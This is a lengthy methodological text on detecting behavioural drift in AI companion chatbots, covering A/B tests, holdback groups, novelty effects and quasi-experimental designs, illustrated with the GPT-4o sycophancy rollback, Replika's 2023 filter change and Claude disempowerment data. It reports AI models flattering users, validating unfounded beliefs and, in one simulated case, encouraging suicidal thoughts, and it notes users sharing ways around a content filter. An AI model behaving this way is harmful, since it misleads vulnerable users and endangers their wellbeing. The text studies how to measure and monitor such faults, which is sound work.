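The best-known failure of an A/B test on a chatbot concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose product that some people use as a companion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

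OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and got good results on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the company had tested several candidate versions. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The update also did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

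Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release said it "felt" slightly off. The two accounts differ on how specific the concerns were. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions.

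The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd flattery, and OpenAI later described replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with an altered prompt and then an earlier model again, all under the name GPT-4o. Anyone comparing April's conversations with May's would need those dates.

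OpenAI wanted to know whether users liked the new version, and the A/B test measured that. It did not measure sycophancy, so it could not detect it. A larger test would probably have made things worse, because users' preference for the flattering version would have looked even more certain.

Approval is a particularly bad substitute for a direct measure of sycophancy, because sycophancy can raise approval. The woman who believes that her colleagues are plotting against her may well give a thumbs-up to a companion that agrees, and come back the next evening to tell it more. Meta's team noticed a related problem, that users tend to give thumbs-up ratings at the end of conversations, where flattery and polite goodbyes are common, and decided not to train its chatbot directly on these ratings.

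An operator can guard against this by requiring a new version to pass a test for the fault before considering its popularity. Slingshot AI does so with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes live tests of new system prompts in which the company first excludes any prompt that does worse on prepared tests of safety or sycophancy. From the rest, it adopts the one that most increases the share of users who return the next day. An operator would do better still to grade the live conversations too, as OpenAI did for replies about self-harm in its online experiments of August 2026.

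### Small steps that add up

Restoring the earlier version did not rid ChatGPT of flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates. An A/B test of HH against GG could only have measured how much more sycophantic HH was than GG, which was already too sycophantic.

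The same thing can happen gradually over many updates. Suppose a companion agrees with 34% of unfounded beliefs, and each of its next eight updates raises the rate by one point. The operator tests each update against the version before it and stops any release that raises agreement by more than two points.

| After update | Agreement | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original version |
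|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +1 point | +1 point |
| 2 | 36% | +1 point | +2 points |
| 4 | 38% | +1 point | +4 points |
| 8 | 42% | +1 point | +8 points |

Eight updates that each raise agreement by one point all pass, though the operator would never have approved a single update that raised it by eight points. The operator probably would not even detect a given one-point rise. With 2,300 belief turns in each group, a test has only about an 11% chance of flagging one, and there is about a 40% chance that none of the eight tests flags a rise.

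The remedy is a holdback group, a random set of users whom the operator keeps on an old version for a long time. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes such groups as common in online experiments. In the example, comparing 2,300 belief turns from the holdback group with 2,300 from users on the latest version would show a rise of eight points, with a margin of error of about three. The operator could instead add up the results of the eight separate tests, but their errors would accumulate, giving a margin of about eight points.

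Published results suggest that small changes can accumulate in this way. The share of positive replies from Meta's characters rose by 16 points over the first eight versions, though five of the seven changes between versions were smaller than three points. Nie and colleagues do not mention a holdback group. Their chart of cumulative engagement rises steeply, and they acknowledge that the model updates do not account for the whole increase.

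Zhu and colleagues ran eight rounds of tests on Slingshot AI's Ash to accumulate small gains. Each round lasted about 48 hours, and they adopted a new prompt in seven of them. Only two rounds gave a clear result on their own. Multiplying the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day retention, but this is too high because the company picked the prompt with the best result each time, and the best result is usually partly luck. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that this bias, the winner's curse, is larger when results are noisier. After correcting for it, Zhu and colleagues estimate a gain of 13.2%.

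If retention can rise through steps too small to detect individually, so can any unwanted habit that helps to raise it. Ash's checks for sycophancy reduce that risk, but they could also miss a gradual increase if they compare each prompt only with the previous one. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways. Keeping a random group of users on the original prompt, while giving them every other change, would have measured the total effect of the prompt changes directly.

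*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) says that business AI platforms often cannot keep a control group on an old model (a holdback group) because of the maintenance cost and the inconsistent experience for users. A supplier may also withdraw the old model. Withholding an urgent safety fix from the holdback group would be hard to justify, so the baseline would have to change whenever such a fix arrived.

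A holdback comparison also measures only the combined effect of all the updates. To find out which update raised agreement, the operator still needs the separate tests, or a new holdback group every few months. An operator that cannot keep an old version in service can at least store it and occasionally replay recent conversations through it, which would reveal accumulated drift in single replies.

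### Effects that take longer than a week

OpenAI's first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A week of conversations can show whether a new model is more agreeable in its first reply, but other effects of an update build up gradually as the companion stores notes from its own agreeable replies and users learn what it will go along with.

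Experience from other online services gives some idea of how slow this can be. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts, mostly from companies such as Netflix, Pinterest and Meta. On social media, they report, a change in how the service ranks content takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on how many people visit each day. Suppose an update to a companion will eventually raise agreement with unfounded beliefs by eight points and works at the same pace. After *t* days the rise is

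8 × (1 − 2^(−t/30)) points.

| Days since the update | 7 | 30 | 90 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement, in points | 1.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |

Averaged over the whole first week, the rise is only 0.6 points. A seven-day test would almost certainly miss it.

Short tests usually point in the same direction as longer ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But they list changes to content quality among the exceptions. Facebook, for instance, stopped applying some anti-clickbait ranking rules to a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Flattery from a companion might similarly be pleasant at first and tiresome later, though nobody seems to have published a companion experiment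 long enough to find out.

People may also react to a change because it is new. Sadeghi and colleagues call this a novelty effect when the reaction fades, and a primacy effect when use grows as people get used to the change. In one Microsoft experiment, a button on the msn.com home page that used to open Outlook.com opened the Mail app instead. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. The increase shrank each day, and the team concluded that users had been clicking in confusion and stopped the experiment early. Similarly, if a companion suddenly replied in a strange way, users might briefly send it more messages to work out what had happened.

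*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on novelty in companion-like chatbots. The researchers adjusted a chatbot to be more or less eager to form a relationship, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points.

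Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month, with a widening gap between how sad people with a relationship-seeking chatbot felt when conversations ended and how sad other participants felt. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so part of it may reflect the approaching end of the study. Even so, a seven-day test would have overstated how much people enjoyed these versions in the long run and missed most of the growth in attachment.

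An operator can check for a novelty effect by plotting the gap between the groups day by day. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes software that looks for a steady trend in this gap, but warns that an experiment that starts on a weekend can produce a similar trend. Plotting the gap by the number of days each person has used the new version is also risky because, as Sadeghi and colleagues point out, the people with many days of use are probably the most loyal users, who may react differently from everyone else.

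A more reliable design, which Sadeghi and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Hohnhold and colleagues, staggers the switch. The operator randomly assigns users to three groups: one stays on the old version, one moves to the new version immediately, and one moves four weeks later. In the fifth week, the second and third groups are using the same version at the same time of year and differ only in how long they have had it. If the companion agrees with 40% of unfounded beliefs in the group that switched first and 36% in the group that has just switched, four weeks with the new version have added four percentage points. Comparing the group that has just switched with the group still on the old version shows how much the update itself changed the companion.

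## Choosing baselines and controlling confounds without random assignment

An update often reaches every user within days, before an auditor arrives, so the auditor has only the logs to work from. Because no users were randomly assigned to keep the old version, the auditor has to find a baseline among the users and periods in those logs.

| Baseline for June's conversations | What could still be mistaken for the update |
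|---|---|
| All users in May | A change in who is talking and about what, the season, other changes to the service |
| The same users in May | The season, an extra month of tenure, other changes to the service |
| All users in June of last year | A year of other updates, newcomers and departures |
| Users in a country where the update came later | Anything else that was changing differently in the two countries |

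Each of the four baselines has a different weakness. If agreement with unfounded beliefs rises by about the same amount against all of them, no single confound is likely to explain the rise. If the rise differs between baselines, the pattern suggests which confound to look for first.

### Giving both periods the same mix

A change in the mix of conversations is the easiest confound to correct. In an invented example, users start talking to the companion about their troubles more often, and the operator counts the conversations in which the companion shows a particular fault.

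| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with vulnerable talk | 10% | 25% |
| Fault rate in vulnerable talk | 20% | 18% |
| Fault rate in other conversations | 5% | 4% |
| Raw fault rate | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Fault rate standardised to the old mix | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The companion improved in both kinds of conversation, yet the raw rate rose by a point because vulnerable talk, where faults are common, became more frequent. Standardisation recomputes the new rate as if the mix had stayed the same:

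standardised rate = Σ w(s | old) × p_new(a | s).

Here that is 10% × 18% + 90% × 4% = 5.4%, a fall of 1.1 points. The analyst can get the same result by weighting each new conversation by its type's old share divided by its new share. Each vulnerable conversation then counts 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 times, and each of the others counts 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 times. Weighting is convenient for balancing several things at once, such as situation, language and tenure. But if a type of conversation has become rare, its few examples get very large weights and the margin of error widens. Weighting cannot correct for a type that has disappeared from the new conversations.

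The new mix is an equally valid standard. With vulnerable talk set at 25% in both periods, the rate falls from 8.75% to 7.5%. Using the old mix shows how the update would have affected users at that time, while using the new mix shows how it affects present users. If the companion improves in one situation and gets worse in another, the rate can even rise under one mix and fall under the other, so it is safest to publish the rate for each situation as well.

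The same illusion occurs in real data. The average Reddit comment became 9% shorter between 2010 and 2014. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) grouped users by the year of their first post and found that comments had become 10% to 15% longer in every group present for the whole period. The overall average fell because newer users wrote shorter comments and soon outnumbered earlier users.

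Standardisation is weaker than replay because it matches only the situations that the graders can recognise. It misses shifts within a category, such as vulnerable talk moving from bad days at work to suicidal thoughts. It also removes any change in the mix of situations that the update itself caused.

### A rise in disempowerment at Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of disempowerment in real conversations with Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, shows why comparisons between groups of users need to adjust for conversation topic. In the study, a conversation has disempowering potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user hands moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. In December 2025, the rate of moderate or severe disempowering potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software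 development. If ten in every hundred conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to look back over a year, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. They graded them all with the same system. The share with moderate or severe disempowering potential rose over the year and increased sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Signs that users had actually been misled, or had acted against their own values, also became more common that summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

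The six areas with the highest rates had grown as a share of the conversations. But the rates had also risen within those areas, so the change in subject matter cannot fully explain the increase.

The rest of the explanation is much harder to identify. Users' vulnerability also rose substantially in the data, and the researchers could not tell which of three reasons explained it. Users might really have been more vulnerable (which the researchers think unlikely), they might have become more willing to reveal it, or a different set of people might have been rating conversations. The last is possible because the study used rated conversations. As Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people would have had a failed task to complain about, so troubled conversations would have made up a larger share of rated ones even if they were no more common on the service.

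The increase also happened over several months rather than in one step at the release, which the researchers take as a sign that new models alone cannot explain it. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because Claude users do not all use the same model. Even in December 2025, Sonnet 4.5 handled only about 60% of conversations. If users switched to new models gradually, a sudden difference between models could appear as a slow rise.

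The labels also make behavioural drift harder to detect. A severe rating for distorted beliefs mainly describes what Claude did, such as confirming a delusion, but the ratings for moral judgements and decisions depend heavily on what the user did, such as asking Claude to settle every choice. Those ratings could therefore rise solely because the users or their requests changed, even if Claude's behaviour did not.

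The study therefore shows that disempowering potential became more common in rated conversations and that the mix of subjects does not account for all of the rise, but not that any Claude model behaved worse than the one before. To test that, an operator would need a random sample of conversations from each month, separate labels for the user's situation and the reply, and a record of which model wrote each reply. It could then compare how different models replied to users in the same situation during the same week.

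### Date, sign-up and tenure

When a rate climbs slowly, the cause might be the date (updates, seasons and news), the kind of people who signed up at different times, or the length of their relationships with the companion. Cohorts look like the natural way to separate these, but they cannot do it alone, because

date = sign-up date + tenure.

Suppose each of the three has a steady effect on the companion's rate of agreement with unfounded beliefs. Measuring everything in months,

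rate = c + x × date + y × sign-up + z × tenure.

Now choose any number k, add it to y and z, and subtract it from x. The predicted rate changes by

k × sign-up + k × tenure − k × date = 0.

So if one set of effects fits the data, infinitely many others fit exactly as well. Replacing the date with sign-up plus tenure shows what the data can reveal:

rate = c + (x + y) × sign-up + (x + z) × tenure.

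The analyst can learn the two sums but not the three separate effects. These invented figures illustrate the problem.

| Joined in | Agreement in January | Agreement in February | Agreement in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| February | – | 31% | 32% |
| March | – | – | 32% |

The companion may be becoming more agreeable by one point a month with everyone (x = 1, and the other effects are zero). Alternatively, the deployed system may not have changed, while each month of a relationship adds a point and each month's newcomers start a point higher than the previous month's (x = 0, y = 1, z = 1). The first explanation is simpler, but both produce exactly this table. The operator should withdraw an update in the first case and look at memory and recruitment in the second.

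Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem. It arises when they ask whether attitudes change because people grow older, because times change, or because generations differ. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* sets out the same algebra for those three effects. According to *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, the problem remains even if researchers observe the whole population or follow several cohorts over time, so an operator with a perfect record of every conversation would still face it. Statistical models often give a single answer, but only by adding a constraint that chooses one solution, and readers may not notice the constraint.

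One option is bounding analysis, in which researchers state an assumption and work out the range of answers it allows. In the table, x + z = 1, so if an experiment had shown that each month of tenure adds between 0 and 0.4 points, the effect of the date would be between 0.6 and 1 point a month.

The other option is to look for changes that are not steady. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that only the linear parts of the three effects are confounded with one another. Analysts can estimate bends and jumps without extra constraints, which researchers have known since at least 1983.

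### What a release date can settle

An update can cause a sudden jump in behaviour. Suppose agreement rises from 34% to 38% between 31 May and 2 June among people who joined last week, last winter and two years ago. Users' tenure barely changes in two days and their sign-up dates don't change at all, so something that happened around 1 June must have caused the rise. An interrupted time series measures the jump by fitting a trend to the days before the update, extending it past the update and comparing it with the actual figures. Lee and colleagues applied this design to daily forum posts around the release of GPT-5.

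To judge whether the jump is unusual, the operator can repeat the measurement on 50 dates when it changed nothing. Rates can vary a good deal while a model stays in service, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT, so some of those dates will also show jumps. If 1 June does not stand out among them, there is little reason to blame the update. The design misses effects that build up slowly, and it cannot separate the update's effect from that of anything else that happened on the same day.

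A group that has not yet received the update can help with both problems. Suppose the operator releases it in Canada on 1 June and in Ireland on 1 July. Between May and June, agreement rises from 34% to 40% in Canada and from 30% to 32% in Ireland. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(40 − 34) − (32 − 30) = 4 points.

The two-point rise in Ireland is used to estimate how much Canada would have changed anyway. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls this method arguably the most popular research design for estimating causal effects without random assignment.

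The countries can start at different levels, but the method depends on parallel trends, meaning that the gap between them would have stayed the same without the update. If Canada's rate had already been pulling away from Ireland's by a point a month, the update added only three points. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes extending the gap's earlier trend in such cases instead of assuming that the gap would have stayed constant. The analyst must then assume that the earlier trend would have continued without the update.

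The obvious check is to plot the gap between the groups for several months before the release, but a reassuring plot doesn't prove that the groups were on the same trend. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined how an online consultation system affected antibiotic prescribing in medical practices. The usual check found no significant difference in the year before the late adopters joined. Yet when the researchers assumed that the small difference they observed would continue in a straight line, the system's estimated effect was no longer significant in any later period. An operator can run the same test and report how large a difference in trends would overturn the result.

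Parallel trends is untestable when all the updated users switch at once, according to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), but releasing the update in several waves makes some versions of the assumption partly testable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the coding tool Cursor, warns that with staggered releases the standard regression can give wrong results when an effect changes over time.

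Suppose the update adds four points to agreement in its first month and two more in its second. In July, Ireland receives the update and agreement there rises by four points, while agreement in Canada, now in its second month with the update, rises by two. Using Canada as the comparison for Ireland subtracts those two points and gives half the true effect. Comparing each wave only with users who are still waiting for the update avoids this error.

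Difference-in-differences also needs a stable mix of users within each country if the analyst samples different people each month. If an advertising campaign brings lonelier people to the companion in Canada but not in Ireland, the estimate will include the effect of their arrival. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, work out the bias from ignoring such changes and the precision lost by allowing for them when none occurred. They also offer a test to help analysts decide whether to allow for them. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) shows that one common way of adjusting for users' characteristics is generally biased when the mix changes. The operator can follow the same people through both months, or standardise each country's figures to its own earlier mix.

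### Replika's change in February 2023

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, a subscription feature, is one of the best-known changes to a dedicated companion. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed the feature for users everywhere. Companions that had previously taken part in erotic scenes now replied "let's change the subject".

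*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied the reaction to the update in 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the update, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 positive and 141 negative. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts with terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (0.13% to 0.65% of all posts).

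To rule out a seasonal pattern, the team compared these changes with the same weeks of 2022. It also compared them with another Replika update, a feature called Ask Replika that arrived in June 2023.

| | Change in the share of negative posts |
|---|---|
| Removal of erotic roleplay, February 2023 | +11 points |
| Same weeks of 2022 | −1 point |
| Ask Replika update, June 2023 | −4 points |

The difference-in-differences is 12 points against the previous year and 15 against the other update. These comparisons make it unlikely that the forums are gloomy every February, or that every Replika update provokes such a reaction. The posts also support a connection to the update. The researchers judged that 60 of 100 posts a classifier had marked as sad linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika.

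De Freitas and colleagues accept that this design cannot establish causation. The age checks arrived when the company removed erotic roleplay, news of the Italian order was spreading, and the company may have adjusted its filters several more times. The people posting may also have changed, since daily posts quadrupled and many of the extra posts may have come from upset users who don't normally post. Following people who posted both before and after the change would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

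The study also measured users' reactions rather than Replika's replies, so it could not have shown, for instance, whether the new filters made companions colder in conversations unrelated to sex. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 320 companion users to imagine different updates. People who imagined their companion had turned cold expected to mourn it much more than those who imagined no change (51 against 8 on a 100-point scale). This is causal evidence about imagined updates, but it doesn't establish what happened in February.

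Replika's owner ended the episode on 24 March by letting users restore their old companions, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. It could then have learned more from its own logs by comparing replies to people who joined in the last days of January with replies to those who joined in the first days of February. The two groups had almost the same tenure, but only the January group could restore a companion, so the comparison would have come close to a random experiment. It would have had to include everyone in the January group, whether or not they restored a companion, since those who did probably differed from those who did not. Any operator that grants or withdraws a feature by sign-up date can make a similar comparison.

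Outsiders without access to logs can make before-and-after comparisons from dated public posts. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) identified 3,451 active Replika users on Reddit and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. But a user's first forum post may come long after their first conversation with Replika, and such data describes the users rather than the companion.

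### Users who leave

Even with a clear release date, a rate can change because some users have left. Suppose half of an app's users have companions that agree with 40% of unfounded beliefs, and the other half have more sceptical companions that agree with 20%. The average across users is 30%. If half the people with sceptical companions leave, the average rises to 33.3%, although no companion has changed.

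Longer-term studies of companion users can lose far more people than that. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) took part again, mostly because 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 who were still active returned.

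Those who returned to the survey were not typical of the original group. Other things being equal, each additional standard deviation of chatbot use was associated with 37% lower odds of returning, and each additional standard deviation of well-being with 27% lower odds. Among those who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and the heavier users were the least likely to have stopped. An auditor who relies on repeated surveys therefore faces losses from both the survey and the app, which can distort the results in opposite directions.

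Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning for the second survey and adjusts the results for it. They acknowledge that this cannot remove bias from characteristics they did not measure. They also had no access to Character.AI's records of model or policy changes, so they could not tell whether the chatbots had changed between surveys.

An operator can check this better by comparing the replies that leavers and stayers received before the update. If the companion agreed equally often with both groups, departures are less likely to explain a later rise in agreement. The operator can also restrict the comparison to people who were active in both periods. Barbosa and colleagues grouped Reddit users by how long they eventually stayed and found that those who stayed longer had posted more from the start. Because less active users left sooner,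 users with longer tenure seemed to post more.

Restricting the data to users who stayed leaves out those whom an update drove away, who may have received its worst replies. The operator can count the departures and read a sample of final conversations, as far as its privacy rules allow. It can also replay departed users' earlier conversations through the new version to estimate how it would have replied.

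### Replies from a different model

The model a user is talking to can change without an update, sometimes without the user knowing. ChatGPT has a safety router that can pass a single message to a stricter model when the conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT reveals the switch only if the user asks. It also describes a technical review which found that even harmless emotional messages often went to the stricter model.

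The messages that a router may send to a stricter model are the ones that matter most to someone studying a companion. Suppose the model a user has chosen agrees with 40% of unfounded beliefs and the stricter model agrees with 10%. If the router sends the stricter model 20% of the messages expressing such beliefs, overall agreement is 34%. If the operator lowers the router's threshold and the share rises to 50%, agreement falls to 25%. This is real behavioural drift, because users now get different replies, but neither model has changed. If a model update was released the same week, a researcher could wrongly credit it with the improvement, which would disappear if the operator reset the threshold.

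To check for routing effects, the operator can record which model wrote each reply. It should still calculate the main rate from all belief messages, whichever model answered them. Looking only at replies from the chosen model creates a new confound. If the router starts sending more of the grave beliefs to another model, the chosen model is left with milder ones, which it agrees with more often, so it appears to get worse. Replaying one fixed set of messages through each model avoids this. Outside auditors usually have no record of which model wrote each reply and can measure only the combined result.

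Users also switch models on purpose. If people who dislike a new version go back to the old one, those who stay are the ones who get on well with it, so comparing each version's current users will make the new one look better than it is. It is better to count people in the group they belonged to on the day of the release, whatever they use later, and to report how many have switched. This shrinks the measured difference between the versions, but users' preferences no longer affect who is in each group.

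The operator should also mark every edit to the system prompt on the chart of each behaviour. If an edit and a new model arrive on the same day, the operator can separate their effects by replay but not from the logs. Complaints about an update may also prompt an edit. After users called GPT-5 cold, OpenAI made its tone warmer, so data from the months after that release do not come from a single version.

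### Seasons, age limits and advice from other users

School holidays, exam periods and Valentine's Day can all change what people talk about with a companion. The same weeks of the previous year give some idea of the usual pattern, but chatbots and how people use them can change a lot in a year. ChatGPT was released between the two Februaries in the Replika study, so interest in chatbots may have changed for reasons unrelated to the season. Users who are still waiting for an update make a better comparison because they can be observed at the same time as those who have it.

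News about chatbots can also lead people to test their companions. After a report about a chatbot encouraging delusions, for example, some users will probably type in delusions as a test. An operator can look for this in the first message of each new conversation, which the user writes before the companion replies. If those messages change in the same week among users with and without the update, the news is a more likely cause than the new version.

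A new age limit removes some users and may drive away adults who do not want to prove their age. The remaining users will be older, and the companion may seem calmer simply because it has fewer conversations with teenagers. Researchers can test for this by comparing conversations from before and after the age check among users who passed it. This works only if the operator makes no other change for adults at the same time, and Replika did make one.

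Companion users coach one another, which is an unusual confound. Lee and colleagues studied a forum for people with AI partners that has more than 75,000 members. Users try to recover a companion after an update through what the researchers call steering strategies, such as writing new behavioural instructions or moving it to another platform. Some of the apparently joyful posts in the Replika study were about ways around the filter. If a popular post explains how to make a new version as agreeable as the old one, agreement may fall on the day of the update and rise again over the following weeks, which could look as though the operator had reversed the change.

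An operator can detect a shared remedy for an update by looking for the same new wording in many users' persona settings and checking when it first appeared. It can then estimate the update's effect from the first days after the release, or from users whose settings stayed the same. Those users may be less attached to their companions than users who looked for a remedy, so the two estimates may differ.

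## How a companion's behaviour changes as the relationship goes on

A companion's behaviour towards one user can change without any update, as the current conversation grows and notes from earlier ones accumulate. Comparing two versions won't reveal this if both change in the same way. To detect it, an operator has to track replies over the course of a conversation and over the weeks of a relationship.

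### Within one conversation

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied which conversations pull a model away from the helpful assistant character its developer trained it to play. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes while it produces a reply. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The closer a reply's activations are to the default end of the axis, the more the model is acting as its usual self.

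Three other models then played the users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI itself, whichever model played the user. In a separate test, the further a model's first reply was from the default, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn (correlation between 0.39 and 0.52). In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

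Most of this movement followed what the user had just written rather than building up over the conversation. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models therefore seem to have left their default largely because the messages became more emotional, which is a kind of traffic change within the conversation. An operator that compares early replies with late ones should match them on what the user has just said.

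These models had no system prompt, whereas a companion usually has a persona from the start. "Romantic" was one of Gemma's roles furthest from the assistant end, so a romantic companion may be there from its first message without anything having gone wrong. An operator using activations to measure drift would have to measure from the companion's own normal position.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models also kept less closely to an assigned persona's knowledge, style and character as a dialogue went on, especially when the user had a task to complete. When the conversation was about the persona, the models also became more overcautious. A character written on Character.AI might therefore come to behave more like the underlying model, while a model with no assigned character moves away from its default behaviour.

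Summarising the earlier conversation may not undo such changes. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models in long coding sessions, which are very different from companionship, and found substantial shifts in most of them, mainly in tone and in how the models described themselves. Replacing the older text with a summary did not reliably restore the original behaviour. Companions also summarise old conversations, so an operator should check whether drift persists after summarising.

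In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 people aged 65 or over spoke with a voice care assistant built on GPT-4o in 473 sessions over three days. The assistant followed a plan for each session, and "drift" here means a turn that departed from the plan, for example by doing something that the session did not allow. In sessions on physical wellness, drift rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% (margin of error 25% to 50%) between 60% and 70% of the way through. In five of the six types of session, drift was rarer early on and peaked later.

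In an audit of 12 sessions, the grader found only 15 of the 30 turns that people had marked as drift, though it raised no false alarms, and Viranda and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. The sessions also moved from setting goals to making plans, so part of the rise may come from the stage of the session rather than its length. Each type of session took place on a single day, so the study cannot show whether the same sessions would have gone differently a week later.

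### Four weeks with the same chatbot

The best evidence on change across weeks comes from Chu and colleagues, whose measure of replies by situation appeared at the start. They took their conversations from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which had two parts. In the first, users of dedicated companions donated transcripts, and 98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika were usable. In the second, 110 recruited people talked once a week for four weeks with a study chatbot on GPT-4.1, which had memory across sessions and a short system prompt describing it as an AI companion. These sessions produced 386 conversations.

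Replika accounts for more than half of the roughly 47,000 turns, but most of its turns come from a few very long transcripts. Replika conversations have a mean of 564 turns and a median of 30. Only the GPT-4.1 data can show change over time, because the donated transcripts are not week-by-week records of the same people.

Each user turn goes into one of five situations. The shares below cover all three products.

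| Situation | Definition | Share of user turns |
|---|---|---|
| External distress | Distress with an outside trigger, such as a person, a loss or the chatbot itself | 18.9% |
| Internal distress | Distress with no outside trigger, or guilt about one's own actions | 5.4% |
| Request for help | Asking for or accepting help with a personal problem | 7.0% |
| Significant belief | A worldview or generalisation, stated without emotional charge | 2.2% |
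| Not vulnerable | Casual chat, factual questions, role-play | 66.6% |

The seven reply types include the mixed category of pushback, boundary-setting and referral. The types not yet mentioned are practical advice, expressions of care or availability, and everything else, such as small talk. Two researchers developed the scheme over ten rounds of coding, each covering 100 turns. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled the whole collection, with up to four earlier turns as context for each label. It labelled users' turns and the chatbot's turns in separate passes so that the labels for one would not influence the labels for the other.

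The grader's overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70 with one researcher and 0.59 with the other, and the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.66. The grader did much better in some categories than in others. It found about 80% of the follow-up questions the researchers had marked, but only about a third of the replies with pushback, boundaries or referrals, and 31% to 46% of the replies that agreed with a belief.

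The grading instructions also don't cover much of the running example, because they reserve the belief categories for worldviews and count agreement with a complaint about somebody as emotional validation. The woman who says her colleagues are plotting against her would probably count as externally distressed, and a companion that agreed with her would get credit for validating her feelings. An operator that wants to track agreement with unfounded beliefs needs to add a category for them.

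### From labels to a response policy

Simple counts give unreliable estimates of p(a | s) where there are few turns, so Chu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to the preferences that would explain it. It treats the chatbot as if it gave each reply type a score R(s, a) in each situation and also took account of where the conversation was likely to go next:

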